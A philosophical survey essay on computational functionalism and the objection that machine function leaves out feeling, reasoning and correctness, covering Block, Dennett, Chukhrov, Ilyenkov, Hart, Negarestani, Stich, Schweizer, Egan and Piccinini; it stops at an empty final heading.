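# Computational functionalism without the intentional stance, and the objection that machine function is not mind

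## Functionalism, computation and the intentional stance

Functionalism is the theory in the philosophy of mind that a mental state, such as a pain, a belief or a wish, is defined by what causes it and by the behaviour and other mental states it causes. What the system that has the state is made of does not matter in itself. Computational functionalists add that these causal roles are computational, so that having a mind is a matter of running the right computational organisation. The view took shape in the 1960s, mainly in papers by the American philosophers Hilary Putnam and Jerry Fodor, and much of cognitive science rests on it. Critics object that an account of how a machine functions leaves out something that minds have, whether feeling, reasoning, or the possibility of being right or wrong. People ordinarily describe minds with words such as "believes", "wants" and "means", which philosophers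 call intentional because they stand for states that are about something. Part of the dispute is over whether a functionalist needs these words, and the answer is not obvious.

### Defining a state by its role

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) uses pain as a deliberately simple example. Bodily injury tends to cause pain, and pain tends to make a creature anxious, make it believe that its body has come to some harm, and make it want the pain to stop. The creature also winces or moans unless some stronger desire intervenes. On a functionalist account, any creature in a state with these causes and effects is in pain. In humans the state may be a certain kind of neural activity, and in a Martian with a silicon body it would be something else.

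Multiple realisability is the idea that one kind of state can exist in many physical forms. *24.09 Minds and Machines*, an MIT course handout, illustrates it with a mousetrap, which is anything that takes in a mouse and yields a trapped mouse, whatever its materials.

Functionalists were arguing against two older theories. Behaviourists identified a mental state with a disposition to behave in certain ways, but a single mental state rarely determines behaviour by itself. A man who believes that it will rain, for example, takes an umbrella only if he also wants to stay dry. Functionalists therefore define each mental state partly by its relations to others. The physicalists they opposed identified each type of mental state with a type of brain state. Putnam replied, in a passage quoted in the University of Notre Dame's *Putnam on identity theory*, that one counterexample would be enough to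 refute this theory. It fails if some psychological term applies to both a mammal and an octopus but the underlying chemistry differs between them.

### A drinks machine with two states

Ned Block illustrates such definitions in *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978) with a machine that sells Coke for ten cents. The machine takes nickels (five cents) and dimes (ten cents) and is always in one of two states, S1 or S2. A table specifies its whole behaviour.

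| Input | In state S1 | In state S2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nickel | Emit nothing; go to S2 | Emit a Coke; go to S1 |
| Dime | Emit a Coke; stay in S1 | Emit a Coke and a nickel; go to S1 |

The machine starts in S1. A nickel produces no drink and moves it to S2. A second nickel releases a Coke and returns the machine to S1. If the second coin is a dime instead, the machine releases the Coke, gives a nickel in change and returns to S1. The table describes all this without mentioning memory, though an observer might say that the machine in S2 "remembers" the first nickel.

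S1 is one of the machine's two states. In S1, a dime yields a Coke and no change of state, while a nickel yields nothing and moves the machine to S2. In S2, a nickel yields a Coke, a dime yields a Coke and a nickel, and either coin returns the machine to S1. This completely defines both states. Block (2007) points out in *What Is Functionalism?* that S1 cannot be defined without mentioning S2, because going to S2 on a nickel is part of what makes S1 the state it is, and the same is true of S2 with respect to S1. The definition is not viciously circular, because it introduces both states together and relates them to "nickel", "dime" and "Coke", which we already understand.

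The definition doesn't mention gears or transistors. The machine could even have parts all over the world that communicate by radio. Block concludes that there is probably no physical property that all possible versions of S1 have and nothing else has. He thinks this shifts the burden of proof to the physicalist, but he doesn't claim it is a proof.

The definition does exclude some things. Block (1996), in *What is Functionalism?* (the encyclopedia entry, not the longer essay of the same title), considers a bucket of water. Someone pairs its successive physical conditions, after the event, with the successive states of a simple automaton. The bucket is still not an instance of the automaton, because in a real instance a different input *would have* led to the output and next state given in the table. For example, a drinks machine that gives a Coke for a second nickel is in S2 only if a dime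 would have produced a Coke and change.

Block then gives a crude picture of how this applies to minds, in which S1 is the desire for a dime and S2 is the desire for a nickel. No functionalist believes that a Coke machine desires anything, but functionalists of this kind make the analogous claim about a vastly larger table that would describe a person.

### Function and computation

Gualtiero Piccinini's *The Mind as Neural Software?* distinguishes two claims that are easy to confuse in this example, because a table of instructions happens to capture the roles of the machine's states completely. Functionalism is the view that the mind is the functional organisation of the brain, or of anything functionally equivalent to it. Computationalism is the view that this organisation is computational. Neither implies the other. A camshaft's role in an engine is to lift the valves, but it computes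 nothing, and mental states might likewise have roles that are not computational. Conversely, someone might accept that the brain computes and still think that a state is a pain because of its biology.

Computational functionalism combines functionalism with computationalism. It holds that mental states are states with a certain role in a computational organisation, whatever the system is made of. Its slogan is that the mind is the software of the brain. Usage varies, and the MIT handout defines "computationalism" to include both functionalism and the claim that mental states require inner representations.

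How much the conjunction claims depends on what counts as computing. Putnam once held that everything is some kind of automaton under some description. Piccinini argues that if this is enough for computation, the thesis becomes trivial, since it would be true of minds only because it is true of everything. Cosmologists model galaxies with cellular automata (grids of cells that change by fixed rules), but this does not mean that galaxies run programs. A substantive thesis must identify something that brains and computers do and galaxies do not, such as storing and executing programs. Whether the symbols in such a process must also represent anything is a separate question. Colombo and Piccinini, in *The Computational Theory of Mind* (2023), list it among those that different versions of the theory answer differently.

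### Putnam's version and Lewis's

In *The Nature of Mental States*, Putnam proposed that pain is a functional state of a whole organism. He modelled the organism as a probabilistic automaton, a machine that has sensory inputs, motor outputs and a table giving the probability of each next state. The drinks machine is the special case in which every probability is 0 or 1. One difficulty is that each state in the table is the total state of the machine at a moment. A person can have a headache, expect a visitor and want tea all at once, and a single total state does not separate these. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives this as the reason most later functionalists turned to another method.

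That method comes from David Lewis, who started from the things that everyone takes for granted about the causes and effects of mental states. Block illustrates it with an absurdly small theory: pin pricks cause pain, pain causes worry and loud noises, and worry causes a wrinkled brow. The first step is to join these statements into one sentence. The next is to replace "pain" and "worry" with variables and to assert that there are states which fit:

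∃x₁ ∃x₂ (pin pricks cause x₁, and x₁ causes x₂ and loud noises, and x₂ causes a wrinkled brow)

Philosophers call the result a Ramsey sentence, after Frank Ramsey, whose technique Lewis adapted. Relative to this theory, someone is in pain if and only if there are two such states and she is in x₁. The technique removes all the mental words at once, so neither pain nor worry has to be defined before the other. The Ramsey sentence still asserts that the states exist and have effects. Block describes this as reduction without elimination, and it separates Lewis from the eliminativists, who hold that intentional words name nothing real.

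### Three stances toward a chess computer

Daniel Dennett approached the same vocabulary through prediction. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), he considers someone who is playing against a chess computer and wants to know its next move.

The player could adopt the physical stance, starting from the machine's exact physical condition and using the laws of nature to trace the input energy through the circuits until a move came out. This would work in principle but would be hopelessly laborious. People mostly use the physical stance for breakdowns, as when they predict that nothing will happen because the computer is not plugged in.

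If he knew the program, he could take the design stance, predicting what the machine will do by following the program's instructions and assuming that every part works. He could ignore what the machine is made of, as can anyone who reads the drinks machine's table to find out what a dime will do. Such a prediction fails when a component breaks.

From the intentional stance, he would ignore both the circuits and the program. He would treat the computer as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and predict that it will make the best move given the goals of chess and the machine's information about the board. This prediction could fail in an additional way, because a program can run exactly as written and still play badly.

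Dennett thought that by 1971 the best chess programs were already too complex for their own designers to predict from the design stance, so only the intentional stance was practical. He treated the choice of stance as pragmatic, so an opponent, a programmer and a repairman can take different stances toward the same machine without contradicting one another. He did not claim that the computer really had beliefs, although he later argued that the patterns found from this stance are real. He also held that calling beliefs "information" changes nothing. A man who owns an encyclopedia in a language he cannot read possesses its information only in a weak sense, while the chess computer must possess information in the stronger sense in which a believer does.

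### Content, feeling, reasons and correctness

*Content* is what a mental state or a symbol is about, and it determines the conditions under which the state is true, accurate or satisfied. In Block's example, the belief that John loves Mary and the belief that Mary loves John concern the same two people and the same relation, but they differ in content, and one can be true while the other is false.

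*Sentience* is the capacity to feel or have experiences. Block mentions lobotomy patients who report that their pains feel the same as before but no longer bother them. If those reports make sense, pain can feel the same after losing much of its usual role, which is awkward for anyone who defines pain by its role. His thought experiment in which the people of China jointly carry out the functional organisation of one mind raises the related worry that a system might have that organisation and feel nothing. Writers who follow the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars often use "sentience" to mean only responsiveness to the surroundings. In that sense a frog that snaps at flies is sentient whether or not it feels anything.

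*Sapience* is the capacity to use concepts, and to give, ask for and be bound by reasons. A dog that yelps when it burns its paw shows sentience. A woman who says that the stove is hot and, when asked how she knows, points to the glowing ring shows sapience as well. According to Dennett, whoever asserts something takes on the burden of defending it, and others may ask for evidence that it is true and that the speaker believes it. Robert Brandom later built an account of sapience on exchanges like this. Sentience may occur without sapience, as in an animal that feels a great deal but never offers a reason, and one can at least imagine a system that offers reasons and feels nothing.

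A *normative* claim is about what is correct, justified or required, as opposed to what merely happens. Dennett predicts that if he asked a thousand American mathematicians for seven times five, more than nine hundred would answer thirty-five. His prediction is about what people will do, whereas the claim that thirty-five is the right answer would remain true even if all thousand got it wrong. The same contrast applies to machines. A drinks machine that takes a dime and jams still obeys the laws of physics, and is faulty only relative to its purpose.

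### The roles that define belief

A man's standing under a tree is evidence that he believes it is raining only if he wants to stay dry, and evidence that he wants to stay dry only if he believes it is raining. Lewis's method can handle this circle by introducing belief and desire together, as the drinks machine's table does with S1 and S2. A harder problem is that there is no upper limit to the things a person might believe, so a theory cannot list beliefs as the toy theory listed pain and worry. Block adds that a theory cannot treat "believes that grass is green" and "believes that grass is blue" as unrelated labels. It needs some structure that reflects how the contents of beliefs are related, and Fodor proposed a language of thought, a system of sentence-like symbols in the brain.

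The other difficulty is rationality, since we expect people to do what is appropriate given their beliefs and wants. Dennett argues that crediting a creature with beliefs yields no predictions unless we also suppose that it believes what follows from them. The psychologist B. F. Skinner tried to avoid such assumptions by linking physical stimuli directly to bodily movements. Dennett replies by imagining a mouse trained to take exactly four steps and press a bar with its nose. If the bar is moved an inch further away, a law about movements implies that the mouse will jab at empty air. We expect it to take a fifth step, because we assume that it wants the food and believes that pressing the bar will deliver it.

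The example counts against laws of outward movement, but it does not rule out a mechanical account of what goes on inside the mouse, and Dennett thought that theorists should look for one. He wrote that a theorist who calls an event in the brain a "message" has taken out a loan of intelligence, because a message needs a reader, and that the theorist repays the loan by explaining the reader as a mechanism. Functionalists usually state the role of belief in words such as "believes" and "rational". Can they restate that role without these or equivalent words and still describe belief?

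## The objection that machine function leaves out the mind

Some critics think that no restatement of this kind could succeed, because any account of a mind as a working machine leaves out what makes it a mind. Their objection seems to have no settled name, though "machinic function objection" is a convenient label. It can take the form of an argument with four premises:

1. According to computational functionalism, anything that runs the right computational organisation has a mind.
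2. A full description of a computational organisation mentions only inputs, outputs, internal states and the rules for moving between them.
3. A system could fit any such description and still feel nothing, have no reasons for what it does, and never be right or wrong.
4. Nothing like that has a mind.
5. So computational functionalism is false.

The conclusion follows from premises 1, 3 and 4. Premise 2 is meant to support premise 3, but the step is less secure than it looks, because a description can omit a word and still settle whether it applies. The phrase "gives change" is not in the drinks machine's table, but anyone who reads that a dime in S2 yields a Coke and a nickel can work out that the machine gives change. By contrast, the table does not settle the colour of the casing, since a red machine and a blue one could both follow it exactly. To establish premise 3, the objector has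 to show that feeling, reasoning and correctness are like the colour of the casing in this respect.

An objector might succeed with one of these charges and fail with the others. If only feeling is missing, a functionalist can challenge premise 4 and say that a system that reasons without feeling still has some kind of mind. If only reasoning is missing, premise 4 is too strong, because a dog has a mind although it never offers a reason. The objector should then claim only that functionalism cannot account for minds like ours. Correctness is harder to give up, at least for anything with beliefs, because a state that could be neither true nor false would not be a belief. Answering one charge also does not answer the others. Someone might explain why a frog that snaps at a lead pellet has made a mistake and still not know whether the frog feels anything.

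### Chukhrov on "machinic intelligence"

The philosopher Keti Chukhrov argues in *The philosophical disability of reason* (2020) that algorithms cannot reproduce reason, but she says little about feeling.

Chukhrov uses "machinic intelligence" to mean computation by algorithms, and her objection depends on this narrow sense. The French psychoanalyst and philosopher Félix Guattari, in *Chaosmosis* (1995), applies "machinic" to far more than technical devices. He connects a hammer with the arm, the nail and the anvil, and then with the old guild of blacksmiths. Materials, plans, bodies and shared ideas can together form what he calls a machinic assemblage, and he counts social groups as machines too. A description of machinic function in this broad sense could hardly leave society out.

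Chukhrov directs this objection at two writers who see computation as a way of renewing philosophy. One is Reza Negarestani, whose essay *Revolution Backwards* (2015) defends computational functionalism by name. On her reading, he treats mind as the exercise of functions, so that perception, concept formation and even intentionality could all be turned into algorithms. She also misreads him as complaining that philosophers, in their critique of metaphysics, have only burdened thought with "various disabilities". The phrase is Alan Turing's name for the objection that machines can never do certain things, and Negarestani uses it in the same way.

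Chukhrov also criticizes the media theorist Luciana Parisi, who argues in *Instrumental Reason, Algorithmic Capitalism, and the Incomputable* (2015) that automation does more than carry out what programmers put in. Parisi relies on Omega, a number discovered by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin that gives the probability that a randomly chosen program will eventually stop. Omega has an exact definition, but no program can compute it. Parisi concludes that computation contains something incomputable, and that an "alien" mode of thought is emerging there with ends that are not ours. Chukhrov replies that Parisi's incomputable is only data that an algorithm has not yet produced, so it would not force a thinker to rethink anything.

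The mathematics Parisi cites is also not enough to support her argument. Omega marks a limit on what programs can do, but a given program still has a fixed result for a given input. Based on her reading of Chaitin, she says that the output of a computation is always greater than the input, but a program that adds up a column of figures is a counterexample. Programs often surprise their programmers, but this is not evidence that the programs think.

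Chukhrov finds an older case of the same confusion in the work of Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, who showed in the early 1940s that networks of idealised neurons could carry out logical functions. They hoped this would explain how we know the world. Drawing on the historian Slava Gerovich, Chukhrov reports that they had to admit nobody could work back from a remembered perception to the fact that caused it. If a neuron fires whenever either of two others fires, you can't tell from its firing which of them was active. Chukhrov thinks McCulloch and Pitts failed to compute knowledge and consoled themselves with the network's ability to compute numbers. But people can't always tell what caused their memories either, so this limit does not separate brains from machines.

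### Ilyenkov against the cyberneticians

Chukhrov takes her positive account of reason from Evald Ilyenkov, a Soviet Marxist philosopher who wrote about thinking machines from the 1960s until his death. Cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and organisms, was then prestigious in the Soviet Union, and by 1978 former physicists and engineers held many of the leading posts in academic philosophy. Ilyenkov valued artificial intelligence as a technical aid to thought but objected to treating it as a replacement for philosophy.

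Chukhrov contrasts Ilyenkov's views with those of two advocates of cybernetics, Veniamin Pushkin and Arkady Ursul. They reasoned that if consciousness depends on material processes and the social environment, as Marxists believe, then a system that models society can model the consciousness of the people in it. Ilyenkov agreed that consciousness is social but thought this counted against their argument. He saw thinking as something people do with their bodies, in shared activities, with other people living and dead. The brain, in his view, is an organ they use for thinking, so a model of its workings would leave out most of what thinking is.

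His example was Alexander Suvorov, a deaf and blind man who had attended a special boarding school in Zagorsk and later earned a doctorate in psychology. At a public talk, someone asked Suvorov how his mind could have developed if, as materialists say, everything in the mind comes through the senses. An interpreter spelled the question on his hand, and Suvorov answered aloud that he and his fellow pupils did see and hear, with the eyes of their friends and of all humankind.

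Ilyenkov and two co-authors concluded from this in 1966 that reproducing thought artificially would require building a whole civilisation of machines. As Chukhrov reports the argument, that civilisation would have to be independent of the human one. She adds that no one could program a human consciousness in any case, because a person is never in a stable, discrete state that could serve as the input.

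Ilyenkov also held that thought depends on contradiction. In his satirical story *The Mystery of the Black Box* (1968), a scientist called Adam Adamich builds machines that improve themselves. One of them, a thinking ear, learns to hear every sound on the planet. There is no sound in space, so it has nothing left to learn, but its program still requires it to improve. The machines set up a Black Box to make such contradictions disappear. In the end they cut off Adam Adamich's head for thinking too much and replace it with a memory device.

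Chukhrov holds that an algorithm must either solve or neutralise a contradiction, whereas a thinker can learn from one. Her example is Karl Marx's account of economic value. Marx started from the direct exchange of one commodity for another, which economists had treated as an exception, and used it to explain value in general. She expects that an algorithm would instead collect instances of value and look for a common feature.

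Pushkin also argued that reasoning gradually turns into fixed procedures, so a procedure is simply reasoning in its finished form. Ilyenkov denied that one can turn a procedure back into thought. For example, someone once had to work out why long division is sound, but a schoolchild can follow the steps and get the right answer without knowing why they work.

### How far Ilyenkov's arguments reach

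Ilyenkov's social condition is itself largely functional. Under it, thinking depends on certain relations among bodies, tools and people, with no requirement about what the participants are made of. Suvorov's case looks like an example of multiple realisability, since touch did for him much of what hearing does for others. Ilyenkov rejects the idea that the organisation that matters lies inside one head. A functionalist can agree with him and draw the boundary of the system more widely.

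The demand for a machine civilisation has the same consequence, because if such a civilisation would be enough, then machines can think in principle, however much work it would take to build one. It is also unclear why the civilisation would have to be separate from ours. Suvorov learned to think by joining the existing human civilisation, without needing one made up of deaf and blind people, so the natural parallel for a machine would be to take part in human life. Chukhrov could answer that the machine would then merely extend human thinking, but she would need to explain why the same is not true of a child.

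The functionalist's claim that thinking is computational is easier to challenge. Someone could agree that thinking consists in social roles but deny that those roles are computational, just as a camshaft's role is not. Chukhrov's remark about human instability is meant to support this denial, but it doesn't, because a computational description specifies how states change and so can describe something that changes constantly. At most, the remark shows that nobody could make a complete copy of a particular person.

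Contradiction is a weaker ground for the objection than Ilyenkov supposed. The thinking ear gets into trouble because Adam Adamich gave it a goal with no stopping point, and he would have kept his head if the goal had been better written. Programs can also store conflicting statements without deleting either, and logicians have devised systems in which a contradiction does not imply everything. This does not fully answer Ilyenkov's point, since he was thinking of conflicts that lead someone to form a new concept, as Marx did. Algorithms follow rules, but that does not settle whether one could form a new concept in this way.

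Chukhrov ends by arguing that human beings reason because they are poorly equipped to survive alone and know that they will die. She may be right about how reason arose, but it would not follow that a creature with a different history could not reason.

### Hart on the illusion of agency

The American philosopher and theologian David Bentley Hart attacks functionalism in *The Pool of Narcissus*, an essay in the magazine Das Goetheanum. He compares people who see minds in computers to Narcissus, who fell in love with his own reflection. He argues that the main implication of functionalism is that we are only computers, under the illusion that we are conscious agents who mean and intend things.

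Most functionalists do not deny that mental states exist. Lewis, for example, reduced mental states without eliminating them. Eliminativists such as the novelist R. Scott Bakker do regard our intentional picture of ourselves as a kind of illusion, but they add that claim to functionalism, which does not imply it.

Hart has a better argument about symbols. He points out that a book's contents exist only for those who write or read it, and are distinct from its ink, paper and glue. He thinks the same is true of a computer. The machine contains physical traces, and its code has meaning only in the minds of programmers and users. Even the code's syntax, the rules for combining its symbols, is not in the machine. Hart concludes that functionalists have the order backwards when they try to build meaning out of syntax and syntax out of mechanism, because all three depend on a living mind that already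 means something.

Unlike a book, the drinks machine responds differently to a nickel and a dime, whether or not anyone is watching. So its organisation does not exist only in a reader's interpretation. But it doesn't follow that S2 *means* "five cents paid", so Hart's point still holds for meaning.

Hart says a computer does not judge whether its results are right or wrong, because they need only be consistent with its programming. A bank's program with a misplaced minus sign may run exactly as written and give every customer the wrong balance. The balances are wrong relative to what the bank wanted. Hart follows the philosopher John Searle in calling this sort of purpose derived intentionality, the kind that people give to maps, signs and books. To answer him, a functionalist must find a standard of correctness that belongs to the system itself.

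Hart claims that the problems of feeling and correctness are inseparable because real intentions require subjective awareness, so whatever lacks feeling also lacks meaning. If that were true, the three charges against functionalism would either all be right or all be wrong. However, Hart leaves the argument for this claim for another time.

### Negarestani's reply

Negarestani had already answered objections of this type, though not Chukhrov's or Hart's specifically. In a talk published as *The revolution is back* (2014), and again in his 2015 essay, he describes a "mind-preservationist", who believes that only the human organism could realise a mind. The mind-preservationist declares, "as if he possesses the map of the mind", that machines cannot think.

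Negarestani then presents him with a dilemma. If he does have such a map, meaning an account of what minds do and what it takes to do it, it would serve as a plan for building a mind. If he has no map, he can say that nobody yet knows how to build a mind, but not that it is impossible. According to Negarestani, mind-preservationists hide this gap by treating present ignorance as a permanent fact about minds. They conclude that the mind cannot be built because nobody can map it, and that nobody can map it because nobody can define it. He warns that anyone who accepts one such ineffable thing at the centre of human life will soon accept others, and is on the way to mysticism.

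The dilemma is most effective in disputes about reasoning. A critic who says that machines cannot reason will probably, if asked what reasoning is, mention drawing conclusions, noticing conflicts and answering challenges. These are things that reasoners do, so by listing them she has begun to write a functional specification. Ilyenkov's stress on shared activity invites the same response.

But the dilemma requires too much knowledge of the critic. People can know that something is necessary for a thing without being able to define the thing. Someone who has no theory of money may still know that a banknote nobody would accept is not money. Hart likewise claims to know that meaning requires awareness, and Ilyenkov claims to know one necessary condition of thought. They may be mistaken, but neither is merely reporting that he doesn't know what a mind is. The same requirement applies to functionalists,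 who without a map cannot claim to know that a machine has a mind, or that one ever will.

The reply begs the question about feeling. Negarestani assumes that a thing is defined by what it does, and so that a map of the mind must be a map of its activities. A critic who thinks pain is partly a matter of how it feels has already rejected this functionalist principle, and she knows about pain from having been in it, not from a map. Negarestani's warning about mysticism doesn't answer her either, because the critic can hold that feeling can't be defined by its function while agreeing that memory and arithmetic can.

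### Which functionalism the objection threatens

In the 2014 talk, Negarestani distinguishes functionalists by what they mean by a function. For strongly mechanistic functionalists, among whom he puts the philosopher of science William Bechtel, a function is a causal role. For strongly normative functionalists, such as Hegel and Brandom, it is a role defined by rules of reasoning. He places Sellars between them, as someone who defines mental states normatively but thinks that a system's material structure limits which of these roles it can fill. Guattari's lock and key illustrate this kind of limit, since many slightly different keys will open the same lock, but a key made of lead may bend in it.

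The two ideas of function yield different accounts of the belief that it is raining. A mechanistic functionalist defines the belief by its causes and effects alone. A normative functionalist adds that a person with this belief is also committed to the claim that it is not dry outside. If she then says that it is dry, she has made a mistake, even if every causal process in her head worked as usual.

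The objection therefore applies directly to mechanistic functionalism. A mechanistic functionalist accepts premise 2, that the description mentions only states and transitions, and must show how such a description could determine what is correct. A normative functionalist rejects premise 2 for the descriptions that define minds, because those descriptions mention commitments and mistakes from the start. *Revolution Backwards* is closer to normative functionalism than Chukhrov suggests. Negarestani argues there that purely causal and purely symbolic accounts of thinking both fail, and that the richer kinds of meaning arise when speakers challenge and answer one another. He doubts that the classical model of computation can capture this, since a Turing machine takes no input from its surroundings while it runs. He prefers models in which a system keeps receiving input as it runs, as a player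 does in a game. He thus largely agrees with Ilyenkov that thought is social, but they disagree over whether computation could reproduce it. Negarestani warns that flatly denying this possibility would only make society ineffable instead of the mind.

The normative functionalist gets this advantage only by keeping words such as "commitment" and "mistake". She has not shown that the role of belief can be stated without normative vocabulary, and she still has to explain how a physical machine could be bound by a rule. Her account also does not explain feeling. The mechanistic functionalist can avoid the difficulty about correctness in another way, by denying that an explanation of cognition needs to mention content.

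## Explaining cognition by computation without content

An engineer can explain why a pocket calculator shows "12" by tracing voltages from the keys to the display, without mentioning numbers. If brains compute, psychologists might likewise explain thinking by describing how inner states change, without saying what those states are about. Several philosophers have defended versions of this idea, but they disagree about how much of our ordinary talk of beliefs and perceptions to keep.

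### Stich's syntactic theory of mind

Stephen Stich proposed his version in 1983 as a rival to Fodor's language of thought, keeping the syntax of Fodor's inner sentences but dropping their meaning. A sentence's syntax is its shape and the way simpler symbols combine to form it, while its meaning might be that lager quenches thirst.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems*, Stich sets two conditions for a physical system to contain syntactic objects. First, the states that matter to its behaviour must map onto a set of syntactic types, with a grammar for forming complex types from simple ones. Second, some theory that uses only formal relations between these types must explain how the system behaves. Such a theory might include the rule that whenever a brain stores a string of the form A and another of the form A → B, it adds the string B. An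 observer who reads A as "it is raining" and B as "the street is wet" will see a sensible inference. But the rule depends only on the shapes of the strings, so a clerk could follow it without knowing what the arrow means.

Critics such as Tim Crane object that nobody can say which brain states count as the same symbol without first interpreting them. For example, an "a" in two typefaces is the same letter because readers interpret both shapes as that letter. Paul Schweizer, in *Cognitive Computation sans Representation*, replies that the objection concerns at most how outsiders would have to identify the symbols, since the machinery would run the same way whether or not anyone identified them. His reply leaves open what makes two brain states the same symbol. Stich could answer that they are the same if the rest of the machinery responds to them the same way, which doesn't require them to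 have meanings.

Stich's account is also too narrow to cover computation in general, because computers can process plain sequences of letters that have nothing like the grammar of a language. His theory might still be true of human thought.

Schweizer instead complains that Stich still expects every ordinary belief to match a separate string in the head, as if Jones went to the bar because a line of inner code about lager was in his "belief box". This may be unfair, since Stich's book is subtitled *The Case Against Belief*.

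### Schweizer on causes and meanings

Schweizer's argument starts from the mathematical idea of an effective procedure, a finite list of instructions that a machine, or a person with only elementary skills, could carry out without knowing what the symbols mean. For example, a simple machine might accept strings with an even number of *a*s and reject all others. It computes even though the strings stand for nothing. Schweizer concludes that if the brain thinks by carrying out such procedures through physical causes, the meanings of its symbols make no difference to what happens.

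He accepts that the environment affects thought. A laptop left in strong sunlight may overheat and run badly, but only because the sun has changed something inside it. Likewise, he thinks, anything that appears to be an effect of meaning must be caused by some internal difference.

Schweizer accepts inner maps and other structures that many people would call representations. One of his examples is a brain system that controls eye position. It receives signals that vary with the eye's velocity and integrates them mathematically to produce signals that vary with its position. Researchers knew that something had to perform this integration, and this guided their search for the mechanism. Schweizer allows the word "representation" here if it means only that the mechanism is calibrated to the eye. But he holds that there is no fact about what such a state is "really" about, so no one could be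 mistaken about it.

Schweizer also keeps ordinary talk of beliefs. In *Artificial Brains and Hybrid Minds*, he imagines Robbie the Robot, who lifts his leg unusually high to step over a log. Asked why, Robbie says that he saw the log and didn't want to trip. His words get their meaning from the community of English speakers, as ours do, and the beliefs we credit him with get their content from the same source. So when we say what Robbie believes, we describe the whole robot in his surroundings and learn nothing about the symbols inside him. Schweizer doubts that such symbols could match our beliefs anyway. A frog's brain may contain something that varies with the movements of a fly, but he can find nothing in his own brain or its interactions with the world that corresponds in this way to "There is no greatest prime number".

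This gives Schweizer an unusual reply to Searle, who argued that a mind cannot just be a system for manipulating symbols, because minds essentially have content and manipulating symbols cannot produce it. Most defenders of computational psychology try to show that the symbols do have content. In *The Elimination of Meaning in Computational Theories of Mind*, Schweizer agrees with Searle that they do not, but rejects the premise that content is essential to the mind. He would answer the machinic function objection in the same way, at least where it concerns correctness. However, when he discusses Robbie, he calls the content of beliefs and desires "surely a core feature of minds". The two positions are consistent if content belongs to people in a community and not to their inner workings. But then a description of the inner computation leaves out a core feature of the mind, as the objector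 claimed.

Schweizer's causal argument also counts against formal rules. If the meanings of symbols are superfluous because formal rules already account for every step, then the rules are superfluous too, because voltages or neurons already do that. He could answer that the rules pick out patterns that someone looking only at the voltages would miss, but his opponents think the same is true of content.

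### Egan's gloss

Frances Egan gives content a larger place than Schweizer does, but still outside the theory. In *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, a summary of her 2025 book, she claims that calling a brain state a representation does not presuppose any special relation between the state and what it is about. She also claims that the same state could have had a different content, or none, and that whenever people attribute content to a state, they do so for some practical purpose.

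One of Egan's examples is a mechanism in early vision that helps to find the edges of objects. It takes in the brightness at each point of an image and outputs the rate at which brightness changes. In a simplified version, a row of brightness values 10, 10, 10, 90, 90 gives the differences 0, 0, 80, 0, and the 80 marks a sudden jump. On Egan's account, a complete theory of this mechanism specifies the mathematical function, the steps that compute it and the neurons that carry out those steps. It also includes an "ecological component", which consists of facts about the organism's normal surroundings, such as the fact that sharp jumps in brightness usually occur at the edges of things. The theory then explains why a creature that computes differences can find its way around objects, without reference to what any brain state is about.

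A theorist may then add that the 80 represents an edge. Egan calls this informal characterisation a *gloss*. Its main use is to sort the mechanism's activity into successes and mistakes. If a sharp shadow causes the 80, the theorist can say the mechanism has mistaken a shadow for an edge. But if she had glossed the 80 as "jump in brightness", there would be no mistake. Egan treats a frog's response to a fly in the same way. The theorist may take the frog's inner state to mean "fly", "food" or "small dark moving thing", depending on whether she wants to explain the frog's place in its environment, its survival or how its prey-catching works.

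Egan therefore keeps representational language but denies that the science depends on it. Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, quote her as writing that a computational theory's commitment to meaning is "merely apparent". She does allow one minimal kind of content, in that the states of a mechanism that adds stand for numbers. But she thinks this simply follows from saying that the mechanism adds, which is a compact way of describing its causal organisation.

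### Twin Earth

Putnam's Twin Earth, a thought experiment from 1975, supports the claim that computation does not fix content. Twin Earth is just like Earth except that the clear liquid in its lakes and taps is XYZ instead of H₂O, though nobody could tell by looking at it or drinking it. Oscar lives on Earth and has a physical duplicate on Twin Earth. Each looks at a glass and has a thought he would express as "That's water". Oscar's thought is about H₂O and his twin's is about XYZ. If someone secretly exchanged the two glasses, both men would go on thinking "That's water" and both would be wrong, although nothing in their heads had changed.

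Oscar and his twin seem to run the same computation, since their internal states are the same and would change in the same ways. But their thoughts differ in content, so content depends on something besides the computation.

Some philosophers, including Tyler Burge, reject the first step. They hold that a symbol's reference helps determine which computational state it is, and therefore that Oscar and his twin are in different computational states. Egan's mathematical content avoids this dispute because both men compute the same functions.

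Schweizer draws a stronger conclusion from the example: content explains nothing about behaviour, because the difference between H₂O and XYZ does not change how Oscar or his twin behaves. But whether they behave the same way depends on how one describes behaviour. Both men make the same movements when they are thirsty, yet Oscar fetches water and his twin fetches XYZ. That difference is irrelevant to a psychologist who wants to explain only movements, but it may matter to one who studies how people deal with their surroundings. Twin Earth is also compatible with a wider functionalism, in which the role of a belief includes its relations to lakes and other speakers.

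### Can computation be identified without content?

This approach assumes that we can say what a system computes without saying what its states are about. Fodor denied this, claiming that there is "no computation without representation". Oron Shagrir defends a version of Fodor's view in *The Nature of Physical Computation*. He argues that laptops and nervous systems compute, while stomachs and rocks do not, because only the first two have semantic properties (their states stand for something). If he is right, an explanation of cognition that leaves out content cannot be a computational one.

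The view gives a plausible list of things that compute, but it is hard to make precise. Painting a picture also involves handling representations, but few people would call it computing. Saying which ways of handling representations count as computing may already require an account that doesn't refer to their content. Piccinini adds that computer designers and mathematicians identify computations without asking what the symbols mean, and he thinks philosophers should defer to them.

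In *Computation without Representation* (2008), Piccinini proposes to identify computational states by their functional properties instead. His account is based on mechanisms, which are systems of organised parts that each have a function, as the parts of the digestive system do. In *Does Computation Require Representation?* (2015), he starts from mechanisms, then adds an account of the functions of artefacts and the parts of organisms. A computing mechanism has the function of processing certain states according to a rule that depends only on differences between parts of those states. The states might be voltages or the positions of gears, as long as they have enough distinguishable conditions and the mechanism can respond to them.

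On the mechanistic account, a machine can make errors even if its states have no content. A calculator with a loose connection might display 13 for 7 plus 5. If computing only meant having states that fit some mathematical description, the calculator would be correctly computing an unusual operation that gives 13 for 7 and 5. Mechanists instead count this as a miscomputation, because the calculator's function is to add. Since the standard of correctness comes from the calculator's function, they must explain what gives a thing a function when nobody designed it, and they usually appeal to natural selection.

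### The rock in the sun

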